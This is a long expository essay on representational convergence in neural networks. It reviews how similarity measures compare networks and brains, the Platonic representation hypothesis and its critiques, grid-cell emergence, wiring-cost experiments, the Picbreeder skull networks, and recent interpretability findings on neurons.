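Neuroscientists usually compare a network with a brain by testing how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. They show the same images to an animal and to the network. Using some of the images, they fit each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, then predict the neuron's response to the remaining images. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, repeated this for every layer of 135 networks and kept the score of each network's best layer. They divided that score by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allowed. The fit can give little or no weight to units that don't help, so a network can score well even if much of its activity has no counterpart in the brain.

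Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, involves no fitting. It starts with a table for each network that lists how similar the network's responses are for every pair of inputs. After shifting each table so that its rows and columns average zero, researchers compare the two entry by entry:

CKA = Σ *K*_A*K*_B / √(Σ *K*_A² × Σ *K*_B²),

where *K*_A and *K*_B are matching entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements of points differ only by a rotation or reflection and an overall change of scale. The few directions in which the points spread out most dominate the sums, so CKA is mainly a measure of the global layout.

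The third measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of *n* inputs, it finds the fraction of the *k* closest inputs in one network that are also among the *k* closest in the other, then averages these fractions over all *n* inputs. It uses distances only to determine which inputs are closest. In the following invented example, an image model processes six photographs, a language model processes their captions, and *k* is 2.

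| Photograph | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, language model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, car | 0.5 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, car | 0.5 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Canoe, van | 0 |
| Canoe | Car, van | Wolf, van | 0.5 |
| Car | Van, canoe | Van, dog | 0.5 |
| Van | Car, canoe | Car, canoe | 1 |

The average is 0.5, but this is weak evidence of agreement because randomly shuffling the captions would still give an expected score of *k*/(*n* − 1), or 2/5 = 0.4. With ten neighbours and 1,024 photographs, this chance score would be only about 0.01.

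### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives and training data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that the networks recover the world that produced both.

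Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. The researchers also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models in a pair shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

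They suggest three causes. Each additional task rules out some representations, as in the contravariance principle. Larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best representation. Networks also favour simple solutions, so spare capacity need not make their representations differ.

They also describe an idealised world in which convergence would be complete. A network in this world learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time or come from random moments. It does best if the similarity that it assigns to observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

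log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))],

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments, and both appear in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01, or 5. Now suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events produce the same one. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so networks trained on either will learn the same similarities. Colours come fairly close to this ideal. Which colours occur together in photographs, and which colour words occur together in text, both lead to roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

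Most images and sentences don't correspond one to one. One photograph has many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues themselves give the example that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge to the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but representations could converge to the table of similarities in the idealised world.

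### Similarity by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. One such reason is width, the number of units *d* in a layer. If two networks respond to *n* inputs with unrelated noise, their CKA is above zero and rises roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*. In the comparison of vision and language models, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8. Neighbour overlap is much less affected, because its chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1) doesn't depend on width.

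The CKA score expected by chance depends on each layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies substantially. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact average after shuffling as √(*D*_A*D*_B)/(*n* − 1), where *D*_A and *D*_B are the two layers' effective dimensions and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 50 would score about 0.05 by chance, and two of effective dimension 500 would score about 0.49.

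The other statistical problem is that deeper networks are likely to score higher by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score, which is likely to rise with the number of pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by randomly mismatching the images and captions many times. Each time, they repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They then find the threshold τ that only 5% of the resulting scores exceed. A real score *s* below τ becomes zero, and a higher one becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), so that perfect similarity still scores 1.

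Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations became more like those of the vision models in which items were close together, but not in how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with identical layouts must have identical neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

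The correction barely changes the absolute level of neighbour overlap. Removing the chance level of 0.01 in the same way lowers a score of 0.16 to about 0.15. The agreement exceeds chance, but most neighbours still differ.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of why networks would agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between objects. In this model, a network represents an object by adding up a few directions, one for each of the object's attributes, such as "animal" or "striped". Two networks may pick out the same attributes but give them different weights. Objects that share most of their attributes are close together in both networks, while the distances between less similar objects depend on the weights.

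Bangachev and colleagues also doubt that the effect of width is only chance. A wider layer has room to keep different attributes nearly at right angles, which reduces interference between them and could make wide networks genuinely more alike. This similarity should remain after the shuffling correction, since it depends on matching the right caption to the right image. Much of the trend in CKA disappeared, though the correction may remove too much.

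### Why the measures disagree

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that 1,024 images were too few to test for detailed agreement. If the set contains only a few cars, the vision model and the language model will both choose them as the neighbours of another car because nothing else is closer. In a set of millions, the vision model may choose a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

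When the set grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. Overlap between vision and language held steady only if *k* grew in proportion, so that the nearest 1% of items always counted as neighbours. The two kinds of model thus group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions increased the overlap, but only up to a length of 100–250 words.

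Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to 55 language models. Recent models did not keep aligning better with vision models as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The earlier trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that earlier comparisons had mixed up two questions, whether a measure is local or global and whether it uses distances. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two questions, the paper used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. Two models score highly if their trees contain the same links.

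After correction for chance, tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did. The team then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 0.4, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but the rise with capability also flattened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

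In October, Shi and colleagues disputed the global part of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the pairs of models they examined, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so the tree measure mostly repeated the local one. The other links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend as models grew.

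They also question the correction that had removed the trend in CKA. Suppose the best real match is between two layers with a chance level of 0.05, while another pair of layers in the same networks has a chance level of 0.4. Shuffling the whole analysis sets the threshold near 0.4, which is too strict for the best-matching pair. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, the correction can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85, although that family had only three sizes. In the Pythia family, where the real scores grew faster, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When the comparison was fixed at the middle or last layer, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families tested. It is therefore still unclear whether global layouts converge.

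The result can depend even on how researchers prepare the data. At middle depth in the BLOOMZ family, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when the researchers trimmed extreme activity values, as Huh and colleagues had done, but both fell without the trimming.

Part of the collapse of neighbour overlap in large sets has a simpler explanation. With *k* fixed at 10, a larger set makes the test stricter, because the ten nearest items are closer together and harder to tell apart. Shi and colleagues measured overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. Between vision and language models, it fell about elevenfold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly between vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one Pythia model trained from different random starting points. The rate of decline therefore also depends on how much the two models have in common.

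Much of the dispute arises because the teams used tests of different strictness. If the distances between items are the same in two models, the order of those distances and each item's neighbours must also be the same, but models can share neighbours without matching on distances or their order. The best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis concerns shared neighbours, although the hypothesis itself is about distances.

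### Do better models resemble brains more?

Huh and colleagues briefly extend their hypothesis to brains, which face the same problem of finding structure in images and sounds. From this, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation networks are converging on, whatever moves networks closer to it should also make them more like brains. Two studies published in 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about this prediction.

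Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 networks with brain scans of four people viewing thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the same photographs, and the language models read a caption for each. Among the language models, similarity to the brain correlated at 0.89 with scores on a set of standard tests. Among the vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in brain similarity that performance accounts for, which is about 79% among language models and 28% among vision models.

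*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) covers only vision, using recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. On the public benchmark Brain-Score, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting these neurons' responses up to about 70% accuracy, where they explained roughly half of the variation. Above that, more accurate networks made worse predictions. A second set of recordings showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 model that is more accurate than people on ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

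| | Shen and colleagues | Linsley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 36 language models, 594 vision models | Hundreds of vision models |
| Biological data | Brain scans of four people | Recordings from neurons in macaques, and people's judgements of which parts of an image matter |
| Measure | CKA, at a fixed relative depth | Linear prediction from the best layer, and correlation between maps of important image regions |
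| Trend with performance | Rises, with diminishing returns | Rises, then levels off or falls |

The studies don't conflict on language, because only one of them examined it. On vision, the conflict is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. A single correlation across all models can be strongly positive even if the trend reverses among the most accurate ones. For example, if five networks have accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and brain-similarity scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, the correlation is 0.80, although similarity falls after the third network. But Shen and colleagues report that similarity kept rising slowly among the most accurate models, so a hidden reversal cannot explain the whole difference.

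Both studies drew vision models from the same public library, TIMM, so the choice of networks is probably not the main reason either. The measures and the brain data are more likely causes. A brain scan tracks blood flow, which averages the activity of very many neurons, while an electrode picks up individual neurons or small groups. CKA mostly reflects the broad layout of the images, so two networks could match the brain's broad categories equally well and still differ in how well they predict particular neurons, just as vision and language models agree on categories but not on details. To test this, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same networks and recordings.

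Each study also has its own weaknesses. Shen and colleagues describe no shuffling test, and larger language models tend to be wider, so chance similarity may have contributed to the correlation of 0.89. They avoided the problem with depth by comparing each network at one relative depth instead of searching for the best layer. The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, not reading, so the language result provides little evidence about how brains process language.

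Shen and colleagues also found that, during training, networks became more similar to the brain before their performance improved. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step toward good performance, but the order of events is weak evidence for that. A network might learn broad categories early, which would raise its CKA with the brain, and learn the test tasks later for unrelated reasons.

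The macaque evidence covers few animals and a small part of the brain. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, each of two monkeys saw only 14 images, though the researchers recorded responses to many positions within each image. The neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces. But the reversal also appeared in other recordings and in human behaviour. People marked the parts of photographs that they thought identified the object, and the researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. A moderately accurate network matched people's marks best, while more accurate networks relied more on cues such as backgrounds and even watermarks.

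A watermark can raise a network's accuracy on photographs from the web if those from one source often show the same kind of object, but it would be no use to a monkey in a forest. The networks' objective therefore matches the monkey's only up to a point, and further optimisation can make the networks less like the monkey's brain. This is evidence against the general version of the convergence claim, under which stronger optimisation should keep increasing the resemblance. It fits the conditional version, although the comparison cannot isolate the cause because the existing models differ in many ways.

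The researchers also retrained networks to base their decisions on the regions that people had marked. This made the networks better at predicting the responses of the monkeys' neurons. The architecture was evidently capable of a closer match than ordinary training had produced.

### Convergence or shared origin

Most of the networks in these studies have shared origins, which could explain much of their similarity. Vision and language models learn largely from pictures and text that people put on the web. People choose what to photograph, and they describe it in words that reflect human categories. Koepke and colleagues think broad agreement between the two kinds of model is to be expected, because their internet data overlap.

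Some results suggest that training data affects the scores. In the original comparison by Huh and colleagues, the vision models closest to language models were versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Their similarity to language models fell after further training to sort images into ImageNet's categories. The copies of the Pythia model, which kept nearly all their agreement on larger sets of photographs, shared both their architecture and their training text.

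Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more about common words than about rare ones. They explain this by sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as in an opinion poll. More examples would make two models agree more whether they were learning about the same world from separate sources or learning the habits of the same writers, so the finding is compatible with either explanation for their similarity.

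Shared architecture is another source of similarity. When Shen and colleagues grouped networks by which brain regions they matched, the networks in each group mainly had their architecture in common. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that run well on existing chips. Both habits could make networks alike even if other good designs exist.

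Some evidence, however, suggests that different networks learn similar features. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple adjustable connection. The combined network still worked well, although one original network had been trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. The early layers were the most interchangeable. In many vision networks, these layers respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex of mammals do.

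Similarity between a network and a macaque's brain is better evidence of convergence than similarity between networks. It is harder to attribute to shared data, because macaques don't learn to see from the captioned web photographs used to train some networks. But the designers of the first convolutional networks, the type behind many vision models, copied some ideas from studies of the visual cortex, and people chose the photographs that both the macaques and the networks saw.

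A high similarity score also does not show what the two systems represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a pattern of activity appears whenever an animal sees a horse, and sometimes when it sees a cow in the dark, the pattern might mean "horse", with occasional mistakes, or "horse or cow in the dark". Correlations alone do not show which meaning is correct. Two networks could likewise group the same photographs together, one because of the cows and the other because of the grass behind them. Only exceptions, such as a cow on a beach, would reveal the difference.

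## Experiments that change a network's constraints or training

Comparisons of existing models rarely isolate a cause, but an experimenter who trains networks from scratch can change one constraint, keep everything else the same, and see whether the design changes. Such experiments are the most direct test of the conditional version of the convergence claim. Small networks take little compute to train, so a team can repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

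### Grid cells in networks that navigate

A foraging rat can return home in a roughly straight line without landmarks because it keeps a running total of its own movements, which biologists call path integration. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) describes the neurons that may be responsible. Each of these neurons, called grid cells, fires whenever the rat is at any corner of a grid of triangles that covers the floor. Grid cells with the same spacing and orientation form a group called a module. The triangular pattern is so distinctive that finding it in a trained network looked like good evidence of convergence.

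In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to track position from speed and direction. Some units fired in regular grids, although in a square arena the grids were square instead of triangular. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind found that about a quarter of the units in one layer of their network resembled grid cells. These units appeared only with dropout, a training technique that silences a random selection of units at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

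Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, reported grid cells in networks that navigated by sight, "under a proper setting of training parameters". They also found grid-like activity in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that the grid code is widely useful, but it also means that grid-like activity doesn't prove a network navigates like a rat.

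In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the training target and other settings. Most of the networks learned the task, but only about a tenth of those developed anything like grid cells.

The training target made the largest difference. In many of these experiments the network has to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which marks one location, rather than report coordinates. Grids appeared when each place cell had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, but not when it had a plain bump or when the target was a pair of coordinates. The width of the bump also set the spacing of the grid. When the bumps varied in width and each place cell had several, as real ones do, the grids disappeared. Schaeffer and his co-authors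 concluded that researchers had largely built the result into the experiments.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had trained some of the criticised networks, replied that grid cells appear exactly when their earlier theory predicts them. The theory treats a unit's activity as a sum of waves across the floor. A bump with an inhibiting ring is strongest at one wavelength, so training amplifies waves of that length. A plain bump favours no particular wavelength.

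The triangles come from another constraint, that a unit's activity cannot fall below zero. This favours patterns with high peaks and shallow troughs. Two equal waves that cross at right angles form a square grid, and their sum ranges from +2 to −2. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another form a triangular grid, and their sum ranges from +3 to only −1.5.

The two sides agree that learning path integration is not enough to produce grid cells, but disagree about whether we can learn anything about rats from the extra conditions needed. The theory gives a good reason for the triangular pattern, but it doesn't explain the spacing, which the researchers set when they chose the width of the bumps.

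Later studies dropped the place cells. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) required a code that marks position precisely, keeps activity bounded and never negative, and changes consistently when the animal takes the same step from different places. The best solution was several modules of triangular grids. In 2023 Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and colleagues, who had criticised the early experiments, also obtained several modules of grid cells by training networks on general requirements for a good code of position.

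*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of this research, separates the effects of two objectives. Optimising only for an efficient code of position produces triangular grids whose axes point in different directions. Adding path integration as an objective aligns the axes, as they are within a module in the brain. Because so few constraints produce such a specific pattern, the result supports the conditional version of the claim.

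The mechanism may still differ. In hand-built models, cells that respond to both position and direction help shift the grid pattern, but according to the review, no trained network has been shown to work this way. In 2023 Vemund Schøyen and colleagues removed units from one trained network and found that path integration depended on units with stripe-like activity, while removing the units that looked most like grid cells did little harm. So far, there is more evidence for convergence in the pattern of activity than in how the network uses it.

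### Connections that cost something

A network is modular if its units form clusters with many connections within them and few between them. Brains are quite modular, and Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, asked whether this could be because connections use up resources. They evolved small networks that received eight pixels as input and were selected to detect whether the left and right halves both contained a certain kind of pattern. In one condition, selection rewarded only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with fewer connections.

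The second condition produced much more modular networks. On a standard scale, which compares the share of connections inside clusters with the share expected by chance, they scored about 0.4, against about 0.2 without the cost. Many had separate clusters for the left and right halves of the image. Networks evolved with the cost also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task. A network can solve each half of this problem separately and combine the answers at the end, so most links between the halves are unnecessary. Without a cost, such links do no harm, so selection does not remove them.

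*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiment to tasks in which small problems combine into larger ones. Networks evolved without a connection cost did not become hierarchical, even though the tasks were hierarchical. Networks evolved with a connection cost became modular and hierarchical, performed better, and adapted faster to new environments.

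Modularity can have causes other than pressure to limit connections. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved modular networks by repeatedly switching between goals that shared subproblems. Modularity in a brain therefore doesn't prove that such pressure produced it, although the brain's connections do take up space and energy.

In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues made the cost depend on distance. They assigned 100 units to positions in an imaginary box and trained them to remember a goal and then choose the move that led towards it. Training minimised

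task error + γ Σ |*w*_*ij*| × *d*_*ij* × *c*_*ij*,

where *w*_*ij* is the strength of the connection between units *i* and *j*, *d*_*ij* is the distance between them, and *c*_*ij* measures how easily signals spread between them along all available routes. The constant γ sets how much the penalty matters. If everything else is equal, a connection twice as long costs twice as much.

For comparison, the team trained networks with a penalty on the strength of connections but not their length. Networks with the distance penalty became more modular and combined dense local clusters with a few long-range links, as primate brains do. Units with similar roles ended up near one another, and individual units responded to mixtures of variables, as in the primate cortex.

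The local clusters are the least surprising result, because a penalty on long connections favours them almost directly. The mixed responses are better evidence, since the formula has no term for them. Ordinary artificial networks have no spatial layout and no penalty for long connections, so this experiment also suggests why they need not develop a brain's layout.

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman showed in 2025 that modular wiring does not guarantee a division of labour. They built networks from two modules and varied the number of connections between the modules. The modules reliably specialised in different parts of the task only when the wiring was extremely modular. Specialisation was more likely when resources were scarce and the environment had features that a network could usefully separate. The same wiring constraint can therefore have different effects in different environments.

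### Long messages for common things

Common words tend to be short in human languages. The linguist George Zipf attributed this to people's wish to save effort. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether artificial agents would also develop shorter messages for more common items. A speaker network received one of 1,000 items and sent a string of up to 30 symbols to a listener network, which had to identify the item. The most common item appeared twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on.

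With an alphabet of 40 symbols, a sensible code would give the 40 most common items one symbol each and the other 960 items two symbols. Those 40 items account for about 57% of all messages, so the average length would be about 1.4 symbols. Most of the agents' messages were instead close to the maximum length, and the most common items had the longest ones.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener, for which long messages were easier to tell apart. The objective did not reward the speaker for short ones. When they added a penalty proportional to message length, common items began to get shorter messages, as in human languages. In 2020, Mathieu Rita, Chaabouni and Emmanuel Dupoux used a penalty that increased as the agents became more accurate, and required the listener to guess the item as early as possible. The resulting codes were close to the shortest possible, with no loss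 of accuracy.

The original agents were good at the task their objective specified, and their code was wasteful only by a standard that was not part of that objective. Long words take people more breath and time to say, but nothing in the agents' training discouraged them until the researchers added a penalty. Optimising communication alone therefore did not produce the efficient form found in human language.

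### Simulated eyes

In 2025, Kushagra Tiwary and colleagues simulated how eyes evolve when animals face different tasks. The simulated animals started with a single light sensor. Genes controlled the number and position of the eyes, their optics, and the size of the network that processed the image. Each animal learned its task by reinforcement learning, and those that did best passed on their genes with mutations.

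The task determined the type of eye that the simulated animals evolved, since the physics and the available parts were the same. Animals that had to find their way through a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, broadly like an insect's compound eye, while those that had to tell objects apart evolved a forward-facing, camera-type eye that saw finer detail.

The team also studied lenses. Without a lens, an eye sees more sharply through a small opening, but little light gets in. When the genes could also change how the eye bent light, lenses evolved because they can form a sharp image through a wide opening. Natural lenses solve the same problem, so this is convergence on a working principle.

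As with the simulated blocks that developed legs, the researchers decided which parts evolution could use, and they included eyes and lenses because they already knew about them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when each known type of eye is useful than about whether evolution elsewhere would invent the same types.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiments so far changed the objective or the constraints. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compared networks that produced the same outputs but came from different search processes. It used pictures from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network draws each picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents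 of the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained a neuron or connection. Visitors had no set target, and one lineage eventually led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

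The two networks that draw the skull differ internally. Each network's only input is a position in the picture, so researchers can display any neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network uses only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has irregular patterns in all 12 of its inner layers, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output.

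Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's activity *fractured* because the network computes the same thing separately in several places, in this case for the two sides of the skull. They also call it *entangled* because changes that should be independent affect one another. They compare the bred network to an embryo, which uses largely the same genetic information to build both sides of the body.

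They tested the difference by changing one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights made the skull open its mouth or wink, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense. The paper shows selected examples, but the team published the results for every weight.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was just as orderly as the bred one when they looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They examined other combinations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. The same contrast appeared in two other Picbreeder images.

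### What made the bred network orderly

The two skull networks differed in more than the search algorithm. People had guided one without a target, and it had grown from a smaller network with few connections. Several experiments help separate the effects of these differences. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that process images and text. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved wiring but retrained the weights by gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a term to the training objective that favours regular activity.

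| Network | Search process | Objective | Result inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skull | Evolution | None fixed; people chose | Orderly |
| Kumar and colleagues' copy | Gradient descent | Match the skull | Fractured and entangled |
| Woolley and Stanley's copies | Evolution | Match a Picbreeder image | More neurons and connections than the originals |
| Skull in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* | Evolution | None fixed; an AI model chose | Between the original skull and the copy |
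| Do and colleagues' retrained network | Gradient descent in evolved wiring | Match a Picbreeder image | Partly orderly |
| Sheppard and colleagues' butterfly | Gradient descent | Match the butterfly and keep activity regular | More regular than with ordinary training |

Woolley and Stanley's result suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm, because evolution also produced bloated networks when it had to reproduce a particular picture. Size is only indirect evidence of fracture, though. Kumar and colleagues think the order in which features are discovered matters. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared well before anything like a face, so later features built on it. Nothing about training directly on the finished skull makes a network learn symmetry first.

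The skull that AI models bred mostly remained a skull when researchers changed its network's weights. But no change to a single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye, so the network was less neatly organised than the one people had bred. This is only one example, and human taste influences the models' choices because they learn from pictures that people made.

Do and colleagues also removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, then trained the network further. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. To score the result, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. Removing near-duplicates always scored above zero, while three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on all three test pictures, even with the same number of weights left. Sparse wiring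 therefore helps only when the right connections remain. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original skull study, trained a second network to compress and then rebuild the first one's activity. The first network had to draw its picture while keeping its activity easy to compress. For the butterfly, the method left the output almost unchanged but made the first network's activity more regular.

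They also tried the method on a task where regular activity could improve performance. A small transformer learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. In a typical run without the method, the transformer mastered its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. Adding the second network reduced the steps needed to solve new problems about twelvefold in the median comparison when both versions used weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small. Without weight decay, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures don't include the training of the second network.

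Gradient descent can evidently produce fairly orderly networks if the wiring or objective encourages them. But an activity pattern that is easy to compress is not necessarily well organised in Kumar and colleagues' sense. They point out that the shortest description of a picture of a skull might have no separate control for winking, because the skull never winks in the picture.

### From one picture to large models

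The skull network is a poor model of a language model in one important way. It trains on every pixel it will ever have to draw, so learning the two sides separately does no harm. A language model must handle sentences it has never seen, so its training favours general rules more strongly. Drawing the skull is also easy for its network, which can do it with 24 patterns, so the two skull networks are not a counterexample to Yamins and Nayebi's theorems about hard tasks.

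Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these differences but suspect that large models are fractured too. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have learned one general way of adding, or just more special cases. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from behaviour alone, so they have to examine the model's internal workings.

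Until recently, most interpretability researchers expected the inside of a neural network to be tangled. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

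In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, challenged this view. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. The new version had later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of its last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The old architecture had caused the uninterpretable neurons, so neither gradient descent nor a shortage of neurons made them inevitable. Smaller versions of the network also kept unrelated things separate, with one neuron for cars in general where larger versions had several for different kinds of car.

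Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by examining what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds to unrelated inputs about the author of the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". Facts were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

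Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, according to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). There is also a general risk of finding order where none exists. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose faulty statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions.

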